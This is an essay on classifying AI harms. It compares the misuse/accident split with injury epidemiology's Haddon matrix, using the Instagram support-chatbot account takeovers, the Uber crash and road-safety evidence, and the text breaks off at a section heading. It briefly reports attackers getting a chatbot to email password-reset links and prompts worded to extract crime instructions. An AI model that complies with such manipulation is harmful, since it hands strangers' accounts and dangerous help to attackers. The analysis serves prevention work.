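# Analysing AI harms with injury epidemiology instead of the misuse–accident split

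## How AI harms came to be sorted into misuse and accidents

Researchers and policymakers commonly sort the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) by intent. Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose by using or manipulating an AI system, and an accident is harm from an AI system that nobody intended. Injury epidemiology is the study of who suffers injuries, what causes them and what prevents them. Its practitioners plan with the Haddon matrix, a grid of the factors at work before, during and after the damage, which they can fill in without first deciding whether anyone intended harm.

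From about 17 April 2026, attackers asked Meta's AI support chatbot to email them password-reset links for other people's Instagram accounts, and it did (Whittaker, 2026, *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI chatbot*). Meta notified at least 20,225 account holders. Its *Incident Notification* (2026) to the attorney general of Nebraska described both a vulnerability in the company's recovery system and the outsiders who exploited it. The takeovers were both misuse, because the attackers meant to steal accounts, and an accident, because nobody at Meta meant to hand them over. This raises the question of whether choosing one label helps people prevent the next case or hides measures that would work against both kinds of harm.

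An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. Structural risk is harm that arises from incentives and interactions among many actors, so nobody can trace it to one person's intent or one system's fault. For example, rival developers create structural risk when each shortens its safety testing because it expects the others to do the same.

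### Two surveys and a division of labour

The technical sense of "accident" owes much to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues. They used the word for unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge when designers specify the wrong objective, take too little care over the learning process or make other errors in building a machine learning system. Their running example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If its designers reward it only for cleaning, it may knock over a vase in its way. If they reward it for an office free of visible mess, it may cover the mess with something it cannot see through. Habits it learned in offices may be dangerous on a factory floor. In each case the designer intended a harmless task, and the harm came from the difference between that task and what the engineers built. The group welcomed work on privacy, security, fairness,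 economics and policy, but treated these as separate problems.

Two years later, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) surveyed threats to security. It covered all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, including both attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems. The survey grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017 for specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, lethal autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. It explicitly distinguished its subject, intended harm, from the unintended harm that AI safety researchers studied. It also left out threats that come from the interaction of non-malicious actors, such as a race in which competing groups neglect safety, though it called those threats real and urgent.

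Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both papers, which suggests that the split began as a division of labour. One group studied the errors of well-meaning engineers and the other studied the plans of attackers, and neither proposed that every AI harm must belong to one side. Brundage and colleagues remarked that readers with a different idea of what counts as malicious could still use much of their document, because its interventions are fairly general. This remark, made in passing, already allows for countermeasures that do not depend on malice.

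### Structure

By February 2019, the split between misuse and accidents had become common enough that Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, called it a prevailing approach in the field. Dafoe had co-authored the malicious-use survey the year before. They argued that both words direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, where somebody misuses a technology or a system does something unexpected. Policymakers who look only at that step will favour ethical guidelines, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment of the culpable. The chain is often much longer and offers more places to intervene.

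Their main illustration is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision software, as people who think in terms of accidents would. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency braking system to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that system off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

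Zwetsloot and Dafoe also considered harms in which nothing malfunctions and nobody attacks. Some historians hold that European railways helped cause the First World War because interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise. The railways worked as intended. Similarly, AI that helped one state find another's hidden missiles could push the second state to escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compared such situations to an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

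They offered structure as a complement to misuse and accidents, a perspective that could be applied to any harm, including the Uber crash. Whether structure is a perspective or a third category matters for what happened next, because an event can be viewed structurally and still be called misuse or an accident, whereas with a third category each event has to be sorted into one of the three.

### The split in current classifications

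The most prominent current assessment comes close to treating structure as a third category. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, to assess general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It sorts the risks into malicious use, which includes scams, manipulation, cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons; malfunctions, which comprise unreliable performance and loss of control; and systemic risks, which comprise effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. The chapter on managing these risks is organised by type of response, with headings for risk management practices, technical safeguards and monitoring, models whose parameters anyone can download, and the resilience of society. The report therefore divides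 risks by intent when describing them, but mostly drops that division when discussing what people can do about them.

A broader picture of the field comes from Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, a database based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They extracted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents and coded 1,480 of them by three questions about cause:

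- Entity: did a human or an AI system cause the risk? They assigned 42% to AI and 38% to humans.
- Intent: was the outcome expected or unexpected in the pursuit of a goal? The two answers took 35% each.
- Timing: does the risk occur before or after deployment? After deployment accounted for 62%, before it for 13%.

The remainder in each case went to "other", which holds risks that fit both categories and risks described too vaguely to place. These percentages count passages in the literature, not how often people suffer either kind of harm, and Slattery and colleagues did not try to record likelihood or severity. They also concede that a choice between "human" and "AI" simplifies the many risks that arise when people and AI systems interact. Their second classification, by type of harm, has one domain for malicious actors and misuse and another for the failures and limitations of AI systems.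 But one entry in the failures domain, on AI with dangerous capabilities, lists malicious people, misaligned systems and malfunction as possible causes of the same mass harm.

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (2025), Mia Hoffmann of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University used the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of more than 1,200 reported incidents. She derived six mechanisms of harm from a close study of over 200 incidents, then tested them on a new random sample of 200.

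| Side | Mechanism | What happens | One of her examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Harm by design | A developer builds a system for a harmful purpose | Apps that make sexual images of people without their consent |
| Intentional | AI misuse | A user turns a system to harm against its developer's intentions | Users of the forum 4chan made hateful voice impersonations of celebrities with a commercial voice model |
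| Intentional | Attacks on AI systems | A cyberattack changes what a system does | Users worded prompts so that ChatGPT gave instructions for crimes |
| Unintentional | AI failures | A system errs, malfunctions or produces biased output | An Arkansas algorithm miscalculated home-care hours for more than 19% of beneficiaries |
| Unintentional | Failures of human oversight | People who supervise a system miss or accept its errors | Software flagged 97% of recordings of an English test as suspicious, reviewers ruled over half of those tests invalid, and the UK government cancelled visas |
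| Unintentional | Integration harm | A system works as intended and does damage in its setting | A scheduling algorithm at Starbucks gave staff unstable hours at short notice |

AI failures were the most common mechanism, contributing to 89 of the 200 sampled incidents. Hoffmann allowed more than one mechanism per incident, so the counts for the six mechanisms do not add up to 200. She notes that people often attack a system to misuse it, and that poor model performance and failed oversight occur together. In 48 cases she could not tell harm by design from misuse, because outsiders seldom know which model a product uses. The database depends on journalists, who favour spectacular incidents, so the sample represents the variety of incidents better than their frequency.

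She writes that intent is a spectrum. Many incidents result from negligence or reckless disregard of foreseeable harm, and classifying them properly would require inside knowledge of how a company made its decisions. Where she lacked that knowledge, she assumed the harm was unintentional. This is a sensible rule for coding incidents, but some of what her scheme files under integration harm may be there only because she had no evidence of intent.

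The three teams mean different things by intent. Suppose a company releases a product expecting it to harm some users. Under Slattery and colleagues' wording, the harm is intentional because it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. Hoffmann would call it unintentional unless evidence of the company's purpose emerged. Brundage and colleagues would leave it out, because the company did not aim to undermine anyone's security. Adding up "intentional" harms across such sources therefore combines cases classified under different definitions.

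### Negligence between the labels

The AI researcher David Krueger centred his criticism of the split on that middle ground. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023) is about existential risk ("x-risk"), the possibility that AI leads to human extinction or something comparable. Krueger expects AI to be deployed negligently and recklessly, as with any unregulated technology whose harms fall on others. He argues that calling the result an accident excuses the people who built and released the system, when they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. Calling it misuse suggests that they meant to do evil. In his view, almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a small risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves. He later clarified that he doesn't mind either word but objects to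 using them as a dichotomy.

Much of the discussion under the post was about what "accident" connotes. Seb Farquhar restated the argument that negligent but unintended events may make up most of the probability of catastrophe, and that they would fall between "accident" and "misuse" as Krueger understands the words. Rohin Shah replied that people speak of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing for them, while "structural" sounds as if no particular person or organisation had done wrong. Krueger agreed that this was a good point, but worried that people would then think developers need only be more careful, and would miss the incentives that push developers towards less caution. Another commenter, Olivier Coutu, mentioned that road-safety specialists are giving up the word "accident" because it suggests that no one is to blame.

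Facts about AI can't settle a dispute over the connotations of "accident", but defining the word avoids most of it. Amodei and colleagues counted carelessness in the learning process as a source of accidents from the start, so their definition includes negligent harm. But the category is much too broad. If "accident" covers everything that nobody intended, it groups a fault that no engineer could have foreseen with a brake that engineers knowingly switched off. Better testing might catch the fault, but it wouldn't help with the brake, because the engineers already knew it was off.

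Steven Byrnes, who defended a version of the distinction between misuse and accidents, gave an example that fits neither category. Two countries go to war, each with a highly capable AI that does what its generals ask, and between them the two systems wipe out humanity. Neither system has malfunctioned, and neither country need have acted maliciously. Byrnes agreed that the dichotomy is a poor one for risks on this scale.

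In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) tried to develop a theory of such cases. Kilian argues that a "sharply divided typology" makes analysts neglect slower and subtler dynamics, and proposes three kinds of structural cause. In the first, existing norms or competition shape how people release AI, as when a developer releases an untested model to keep up with a rival. In the second, an AI system changes society, as social media algorithms may have done. In the third, these two processes reinforce each other, which Kilian considers especially dangerous. Accidents and misuse overlap on this account, because misusing a system can bring out its technical faults, and the same commercial pressure to release quickly can lead both to a failure and to a powerful tool reaching people who would misuse it.

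The observation about hurry is valuable because it identifies one cause behind two supposedly different kinds of harm. The theory is harder to use. If Kilian is right that most AI risks have structural underpinnings, the label "structural" no longer separates one harm from another. Kilian also admits to a chicken-and-egg problem in deciding which cause came first. The proposed methods, which are scenario mapping, simulation and foresight exercises, suit a government planning for the next twenty years better than a company that needs to know what to change this week because its chatbot is giving away accounts.

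### What the split is good for

Criminal law treats the same damage differently depending on whether the defendant intended it, knowingly risked it or carelessly failed to notice the risk, and prosecutors need to distinguish an account thief from a programmer who wrote a bug. The law therefore uses more than two categories, and Krueger's post itself includes a slide of legal notions of culpability. People who have suffered harm also want to know whom to blame. Hoffmann knows that the division between harm by design and misuse is crude, but she gives a practical reason for keeping it. It helps to identify whom an intervention should target, which is the developer for harm by design and the user for misuse.

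Organisations can also use the split to decide what expertise to hire, because attackers, unlike faults, adapt. Engineers can estimate how often a recovery tool sends a link to the wrong place by trying it on a sample of ordinary requests, but they learn little from this about the harm done by somebody who searches for a request that misdirects the link and then repeats it thousands of times. In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe found that people worried about misuse were already looking to fields such as biotechnology, where research can serve good and bad ends, while those worried about accidents looked to machine learning scientists and engineers. Hoffmann divides measures in a similar way. She writes that security practices may reduce misuse and attacks but do nothing about integration harm, and that testing can reduce AI failures without curing weak human oversight. If most measures are this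 specific, there is little scope for sharing them across types of harm.

Another reason to keep misuse and accidents apart is that a remedy for one can make the other worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue this for alignment, the effort to make an AI system try to do what its designers or users want. A system that pursues its own goals is dangerous to everybody, but a would-be dictator cannot rely on it, whereas a fully aligned system serves whoever controls it. They conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Their argument concerns hypothetical AI that is much better than humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work, and they say only that the same trade-off might exist, in milder form, for present systems. They also think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle.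 Even so, anyone who proposes a measure against both deliberate and unintended harm has to check that it does not reduce one by increasing the other.

That leaves a narrower claim to test than Krueger's. Sorting by intent may be right for a courtroom or a security department but wrong as the first step in listing preventive measures. If one team lists measures against attackers and another lists measures against faults, a measure that would help with both may look too modest to make either list. By Meta's account, which Whittaker quotes, the Instagram recovery system did not properly verify that the email address in a request matched the one on the account. That check would have stopped the thieves, and it would also have kept a reset link from reaching a stranger whenever an honest owner mistyped an address. If such measures are rare, or much weaker than measures designed for one kind of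 harm, planners lose little by sorting by intent and may as well continue.

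## How to build a Haddon matrix for an AI incident

To find measures like Meta's missing email check, planners need a way to list them without starting from intent. Public health researchers developed one for injuries between the 1940s and the 1970s by studying them the way they already studied infectious disease.

### From typhoid to energy

Epidemiologists explain an infection by the host (the person at risk), the damaging agent (what harms the host on contact, such as a bacterium), and the environment in which the two meet. In 1949 John Gordon applied this scheme to injuries. According to *From monocausality to systems thinking*, he compared deaths from typhoid in a troupe of circus performers with deaths from a nightclub fire and found a similar pattern, with a sharp cluster of cases at the start. Injuries also varied with season, place and social class, as diseases do. These patterns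 are another reason to avoid the word "accident", which suggests chance, as Baker and Haddon noted in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (1974).

William Haddon, the American physician after whom the matrix is named, thought Gordon's scheme was right but that Gordon was wrong to treat objects such as a glass-panelled door as the damaging agent. In *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), Haddon argued that the specific damage cannot occur without its agent, and people suffer injuries without glass doors. James Gibson, an experimental psychologist at Cornell University, had identified the agent as energy in 1961. He wrote that only an exchange of energy can injure a living body, and that the energy is mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical. Haddon independently reached essentially the same conclusion three months later.

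On this view the door is only a carrier of energy, as a mosquito is a carrier of the malaria parasite. A power line carries electricity, a hot rivet carries heat and a moving car carries mechanical energy. Haddon insisted on the distinction because many preventive measures have to work on the carrier. He also allowed for damage caused by a lack of something, such as frostbite from too little heat, and called the absence a "negative agent".

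The other main idea came from Hugh De Haven, who had survived a serious crash as a pilot in the First World War and wondered why others died in milder ones. His 1942 analysis of people who had survived falls of up to 150 feet showed that injury depended on the conditions of the impact as well as its speed. In *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem* (1970), Haddon concluded that preventing crashes was much too narrow an aim, because a better-designed car could save its occupants even when it crashed.

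### A matrix for a car crash

Haddon therefore divided a crash into three phases. The pre-event phase covers what makes a crash more likely, the event phase covers what determines whether it injures anyone and how badly, and the post-event phase covers what affects the survival and recovery of the injured. He crossed these phases with the human being, the vehicle and the environment, and often split the environment into a physical and a social part. In his 1980 paper, he cites a 1968 article among the sources of the matrix and describes the matrix as a family of grids that vary with their use.

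The matrix below has one factor in each of its twelve cells, with a possible measure in brackets. Most entries come from Haddon's 1970 paper and from Baker and Haddon.

| Phase | People | Vehicle | Physical surroundings | Rules and organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-event | The driver is drunk (treatment for alcoholism) | The brakes are worn (regular inspection) | Buildings hide oncoming cars at a junction (traffic lights) | Police lack the power to test drivers for alcohol (a law that makes consent to testing a condition of driving) |
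| Event | A passenger wears no seat belt (wearing one) | The steering column points like a spear at the driver's chest (a column that absorbs energy) | A solid signpost stands beside the road (a post that gives way) | New cars need not meet any crash standard (a compulsory standard) |
| Post-event | Bystanders know no first aid (training) | The fuel tank leaks and may catch fire (a stronger tank) | Nobody at the scene can call for help (roadside telephones) | The town sets no requirements for ambulance crews (compulsory qualifications) |

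Every measure in the event row takes effect after the driver has lost control, which is why De Haven's finding mattered. The last row was the most neglected at the time. Haddon quoted a survey of 133 American cities and towns in which 38% had no agency that controlled the setting up of ambulance services.

Where to place a measure in the matrix is sometimes a matter of judgement. In 1970 Haddon listed fuel tank standards under the post-crash phase, because they prevent fires after a crash. In 1974 he and Baker listed crash-resistant fuel systems under the crash phase, presumably because the tank has to survive the impact. Either choice works as long as the matrix includes the measure.

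### Ten strategies

Haddon also drew up a list of ten strategies, which he considered in many respects more satisfactory than the matrix. He first published it in 1970 in a short article called "On the Escape of Tigers", which dealt with damage from energy, and by 1980 he had extended it to hazards of every kind, including weapons. These are the strategies in plain words, each with an example from the road:

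1. Don't create the hazard. A town builds a railway line instead of a motorway.
2. Create less of it. Cars travel more slowly.
3. Keep it from getting loose. A parking brake holds a car on a hill.
4. Control how fast, or where, it gets loose. A driver brakes gradually.
5. Keep it away from people in time or space. Pedestrians cross by a footbridge.
6. Put a barrier between it and people. A guardrail divides opposing lanes.
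7. Change its harmful qualities. Roadside poles break away when a car hits them.
8. Make people more resistant. An older driver gets treatment for brittle bones.
9. Start to counter the damage at once. Rescuers free a driver from the wreck.
10. Repair what the damage has left. A physiotherapist helps the driver walk again.

None of these depends on whether anybody meant harm, and Haddon himself applied them to deliberate damage. His 1973 paper, *Energy damage and the ten countermeasure strategies*, includes four case studies. Three are about thigh fractures among the elderly, burns and drownings, and the fourth is about how to reduce the damage a mob could do to the White House. Other researchers later applied the matrix to terrorist bombs on underground trains, in *Using the Haddon matrix to explore medical response strategies*.

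### Passive and active measures

Haddon distinguished measures by how much action they require from the person they protect. A passive measure requires none, while an active measure works only if the person acts. Purifying a town's water is passive, whereas telling every household to boil its own is active. An airbag is passive, but a seat belt is active because the passenger has to fasten it on every trip.

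Baker and Haddon advised planners to choose passive protection whenever feasible, because attempts to change behaviour had often failed. In one American town with two television cables, viewers on one cable saw many professionally made messages about seat belts. The campaign, which would have cost about seven million dollars nationally, did not increase belt use. Warning buzzers and lights in 1972 cars made no substantial difference either, since most people found ways round them. In 1974 manufacturers introduced cars that would not start until the people in front had fastened their belts. Even then, only about half the drivers of these cars wore belts, compared with a quarter in other cars.

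The distinction also affects who has to act. Car manufacturers opposed compulsory automatic protection for more than twelve years, and Haddon complained that they did so by stressing individual motorists' responsibility instead of their own executives'.

### The record on American roads

In 1966 Haddon became the first head of the federal agency that is now the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which set the first national safety standards for new cars. Kahane (2015) estimated in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a report for NHTSA, that safety technology in cars and light trucks saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012.

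Suppose that 1,000 drivers without any protection die in frontal collisions with other vehicles. Energy-absorbing steering columns would reduce those deaths by 12.1%, to 879. Lap and shoulder belts would reduce the remainder by 42%, to 510, and airbags would reduce that by 25.3%, to 381. Kahane ran this calculation backwards, starting with the deaths that actually occurred each year. He noted which devices each vehicle had and worked out how many more people would have died without them.

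Americans drove about four times as far in 2012 as in 1960, so the number of deaths alone would be a poor measure of how road safety changed. Researchers therefore divide deaths by exposure, the amount of use during which harm could occur, usually measured on roads in miles driven. Vehicle occupant deaths per mile fell by 81% between 1960 and 2012. Kahane attributed a 56% reduction in risk to vehicle technology and a 57% reduction to everything else, including safer roads, drunk-driving laws and better emergency medicine, as well as changes in who was driving and where. Together, these reductions leave 44% times 43%, or about 19%, of the original risk.

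Haddon favoured passive measures, but seat belts, an active measure, made the largest contribution. They account for more than 330,000 of the lives saved, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*. The only abrupt improvement in Kahane's index of vehicle risk came between 1984 and 1988, when state laws prompted millions of people to fasten belts that had been in their cars for years. An active measure can evidently work very well once a rule in another column supports it.

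NHTSA's later *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019, with benefits worth $17.3 trillion and costs of roughly $1 trillion. These estimates include the effects of standards that manufacturers met voluntarily. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS*, attributed 63% of the net benefits to the federal requirements themselves.

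Nobody can say how many of these lives the matrix saved, because engineers had begun work on safer car interiors a decade before Haddon took office. The record supports his broader claim that measures throughout the grid can greatly reduce deaths even if people keep crashing. Even so, an estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, as Axios reported in *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026).

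### Do drivers cancel out safer cars?

Kahane's calculation takes the crashes as given, so it would overstate the lives saved if drivers crashed more often because their cars made them feel safe. Gibson raised this possibility long before he wrote about energy. In *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving* (1938), he and Crooks held that better brakes would not in themselves make driving safer. According to Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), the economists Lave and Weber proposed a general version of this idea in 1970.

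The economist Sam Peltzman carried out the best-known test, on American rules of the 1960s that required seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, tougher windscreens, dual brakes and padded dashboards (listed in Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he argued that such rules make a crash less dangerous for the driver, who responds by taking more risks. He estimated that the rules had not reduced total deaths, because more deaths among people outside the car offset the benefit to its occupants.

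Critics disputed Peltzman's statistics. Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) pointed to several studies in which belts and federal standards had substantially reduced occupant deaths. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* rebuilt his equations for trends over time and found them too unstable to support predictions. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) found some extra risk-taking, but the engineering benefits appeared to far outweigh it.

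Seat belt laws allowed a more direct test, because states introduced them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belt use reduced total deaths, though by much less than NHTSA had estimated, and found no significant support for Peltzman's theory. Anderson and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2023 with 22 more years of data. According to FORRT's database of replications, they found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5% to 9% fewer occupant deaths.

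Peltzman's strongest support comes from *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, which found that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers gain directly from successful risks, and much more than commuters do. Drivers therefore probably do take more risks when driving becomes safer, but probably not enough, among ordinary drivers, to cancel the benefit. People who use AI systems might react similarly, for example by checking a chatbot's answers less carefully after its developer announces an improvement. Anyone proposing a measure should therefore ask how users will respond to it.

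### The steps for an AI incident

Nobody appears to have published a general application of the matrix to AI incidents. The closest works are a 2019 version for automated vehicles and some 2026 papers that borrow from disease surveillance. The AI matrices in the following sections are therefore new, but they apply Haddon's published method to documented facts.

The analyst first chooses which harm the matrix will cover and who suffered it, since one incident can involve several harms and several injured parties. In the Instagram takeovers, account holders lost their accounts, while Meta had to repair its system and notify the authorities. A matrix for the account holders would include how soon they could get back in, and a matrix for Meta would include its legal obligations. Combining the two would make it unclear whose loss a given measure reduces. *Utilizing Haddon matrix to assess nonfatal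 commercial fishing injury factors* uses a separate matrix for each of three types of event.

Next the analyst identifies the event, the moment when the damage happens. To find it, the analyst has to decide what the damaging agent is, since it may not be energy. When a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, the agent is still mechanical energy and the event is the impact. The agent is harder to identify when the harm is lost money. Suppose a thief uses a cloned voice to persuade an employee to pay a false invoice. The voice is not the damaging agent by Haddon's test, because a thief could get the same payment with a forged letter. The agent is the transfer of money to someone with no right to it, because the firm cannot lose its money in this way without that transfer. The payment system carries the agent, and the event is the moment the payment leaves.

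With a fake sexual image, the agent and the event depend on the harm chosen in the first step. If the harm is humiliation in front of other people, the agent is the image as seen by its viewers, and the event is publication. If the harm is that somebody made the image, the event is its creation, so a website that blocks the upload acts after the event. The agent can also be the absence of something people need, which Haddon called a negative agent. When the Arkansas algorithm wrongly cut people's home-care hours, the lack of care harmed them.

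The comparison with energy is loose. A car's energy dissipates in the crash, but people can copy a published image and start the damage again. Engineers can measure how much force a body withstands, but losing the same amount of money may ruin one household and barely affect another. The method works best for sudden harm. Haddon proposed defining injuries as damage that shows within 48 hours, although he saw no logical reason to treat slower damage differently. If someone comes to harm over months of conversations with a chatbot, the analyst may have to choose one decisive moment or draw up several matrices.

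Choosing a different event also moves measures from one row to another. The table shows where four measures against the false invoice fall under three choices of event.

| Measure | The employee believes the caller | The payment leaves | The thief withdraws the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff learn about cloned voices | Pre-event | Pre-event | Pre-event |
| The employee rings back on a known number before paying | Post-event | Pre-event | Pre-event |
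| The receiving bank freezes the account | Post-event | Post-event | Pre-event |
| An insurer repays the firm | Post-event | Post-event | Post-event |

The best choice of event for this harm is the moment the payment leaves, because the firm then loses control of its money, even though a bank may still recover it. A team that picked the first event instead might dismiss the return call as cleanup, although the call would prevent the whole loss. The event row lists whatever limits the damage as the payment leaves, such as a cap on the size of a single payment.

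In the third step, the analyst writes a timeline before filling in the grid. It should begin well before the trigger and continue until the person harmed has recovered or stopped trying to recover. A timeline of the 2018 Uber crash that began when the car's sensors detected the pedestrian would miss the engineers' earlier decision to switch off the emergency brake.

The analyst then sorts the timeline into four columns. *Applying the Haddon Matrix to Frontline Care Preparedness and Response* notes that users of the matrix can rename the columns to fit the setting. For AI incidents, the columns are people, the AI system, the technical surroundings (platforms, payment systems or roads), and rules and organisations. The people column includes attackers, users and staff as well as the person harmed, so the analyst has to record whose action each entry describes. An AI agent, meaning an AI system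 that takes actions with tools over many steps, belongs in the AI system column even if it does an employee's job. Commercial pressure and other structural causes go under rules and organisations.

In the fifth step, the analyst marks each entry as documented if an investigation, court record or company statement supports it, and as inferred if not. A factor may be missing from the documents only because investigators didn't look for it. Haddon noticed that crash statistics rarely listed vehicle faults as causes, because few investigators examined the vehicles adequately. Yet death rates fell in states that introduced vehicle inspections, which suggested that such faults were more common than the statistics showed.

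Finally, the analyst writes one possible measure beside each entry. If none comes to mind, the analyst can go through the ten strategies. An entry is an intervention point if somebody could change it to prevent or reduce the harm. The table applies the last three steps to part of the Uber crash, using the facts Zwetsloot and Dafoe reported.

| Entry | Cell | Basis | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
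| The emergency brake was off | Pre-event, AI system | Documented | The car cannot drive itself unless the brake is on |
| Engineers were under pressure to impress a new chief executive | Pre-event, rules and organisations | Documented | Managers judge the unit on its safety tests as well as on smooth rides |
| Nobody outside the team had to approve switching off the brake | Pre-event, rules and organisations | Inferred | A safety officer from outside the team has to agree |
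| The car hit the victim fast enough to kill | Event, AI system | Documented | Test cars keep to a lower speed |

### Common errors

A completed matrix doesn't rank measures by how much they would achieve. Haddon warned that his analysis "does not provide a formula" for particular cases. The most important cause isn't necessarily the best one to target. Baker and Haddon wrote that psychological factors may start many crashes, but this doesn't mean that psychological screening of drivers is worth the money. An airbag or a good guardrail saves lives whether the driver is drunk, inexperienced or suicidal, or the brakes have failed. They added that it is wrong to call a measure worthwhile "if it saves just one life" when the same money could save more than one. Carol Runyan later proposed criteria for choosing between measures.

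Hindsight is harder to avoid, because anyone who knows how an incident ended can pick out the warning that mattered. The analyst should ask whether the people involved had that warning at the time, and whether it stood out from others. Hindsight can also make an analyst too lenient towards organisations. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) examined disasters such as the space shuttle Challenger explosion and found that people had often known of the danger beforehand, but social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting.

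Another error is to fill the people column with the victim's mistakes. Haddon saw this throughout road safety, and compared it to fighting polio by keeping children away from swimming pools when a vaccine was available. Baker and Haddon pointed out that if a driver fails to see a car coming from the right, people blame the driver and overlook the building that blocked the view. It helps to look in the other three columns for whatever made each person's action likely. If one entry is "the employee trusted the voice", another should address why one employee could release the payment alone.

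The cells also interact. In Haddon's example of an industrial machine, the worker's body and the moving parts sit in separate cells, but the injury happens when they meet. He suggested drawing arrows between cells to show this. Analysts who leave out the arrows get a list of separate faults and may miss a harm that no single fault would have caused.

### The objection from systems safety

Some safety researchers think this last weakness is too fundamental to fix with arrows. Systems safety, a field that owes much to the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people, organisations and incentives. Kroll and colleagues apply Leveson's work to AI and argue that an accident can happen even when no component has failed, because it arises from the way components interact. They direct this argument at AI companies that treat a good test score as evidence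 of safety, but it applies just as well to a grid that divides an incident into twelve boxes.

One of their examples is an American machine learning model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients. Its developers used the cost of patients' past care as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been concerned about bias. In a matrix, the cost measure would go under the AI system and the unequal spending under rules and organisations, and neither entry would look especially dangerous alone.

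An analyst could still find a remedy without understanding the interaction fully. Replacing the cost measure with a direct measure of illness would reduce the harm, and so would equal access to care, though that would take far longer. Haddon wrote that his own method centres on ways to reduce damage and not on causes. His example was pasteurisation, which protects people who drink milk even if nobody knows which germs are in it. Researchers who use the matrix today often describe it modestly. *Pedestrian Safety Among High School Runners*, for example, uses one to generate ideas for interventions.

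Analysts can use a Haddon matrix to identify possible safety measures, but it does not model how a system will behave once someone adopts one. For the Uber crash, one such measure would be to keep emergency braking enabled. Engineers would need a simulation or closed-track trials to find out whether an oversensitive brake would then cause other drivers to rear-end the test car.

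## Why one measure can prevent both deliberate and unintended harm

A Haddon matrix can list measures against both thieves and faults, but it doesn't show whether any one measure works against both. The best evidence on that comes from deaths by poisoning and shooting, which can be deliberate or accidental and which governments have counted for decades.

### How statisticians record intent

Most countries code causes of death with the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD). For an injury, the code records both the mechanism, or how the injury happened, and whether anyone intended it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sorts these codes into an external cause matrix, with a row for each mechanism and a column for each intent. Unlike a Haddon matrix, it has no phases. The table shows three rows of the *External Cause of Injury Mortality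 Matrix for ICD-10*, without its column for legal intervention and war.

| Mechanism | Unintentional | Suicide | Homicide | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut or pierce | W25–W29, W45 | X78 | X99 | Y28 |
| Drowning | W65–W74 | X71 | X92 | Y21 |
| Fall | W00–W19 | X80 | Y01 | Y30 |

Adding up a column gives all homicides, whatever the weapon, which helps police plan their work. Adding up a row gives all deaths from falls, whether the person slipped, jumped or was pushed. The row total is more useful to an engineer designing a bridge, because a high enough railing prevents all three kinds of fall.

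When officials can't tell whether someone jumped or slipped, they record the intent as undetermined and still count the death as a fall. Analysts can't do this with Hoffmann's scheme for AI incidents, because they have to decide on intent before choosing one of her six mechanisms. If a database instead recorded "payment to the wrong account" as the mechanism and intent separately, analysts could count these payments without deciding whether each was fraud or error.

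Someone who wants to die might respond to a railing by looking for another bridge, which someone who would have slipped has no reason to do. The benefit of a measure aimed at the mechanism therefore depends on displacement, which means switching to another method or target when the first is blocked. Suicide researchers call this method substitution.

### Carbon monoxide in British gas

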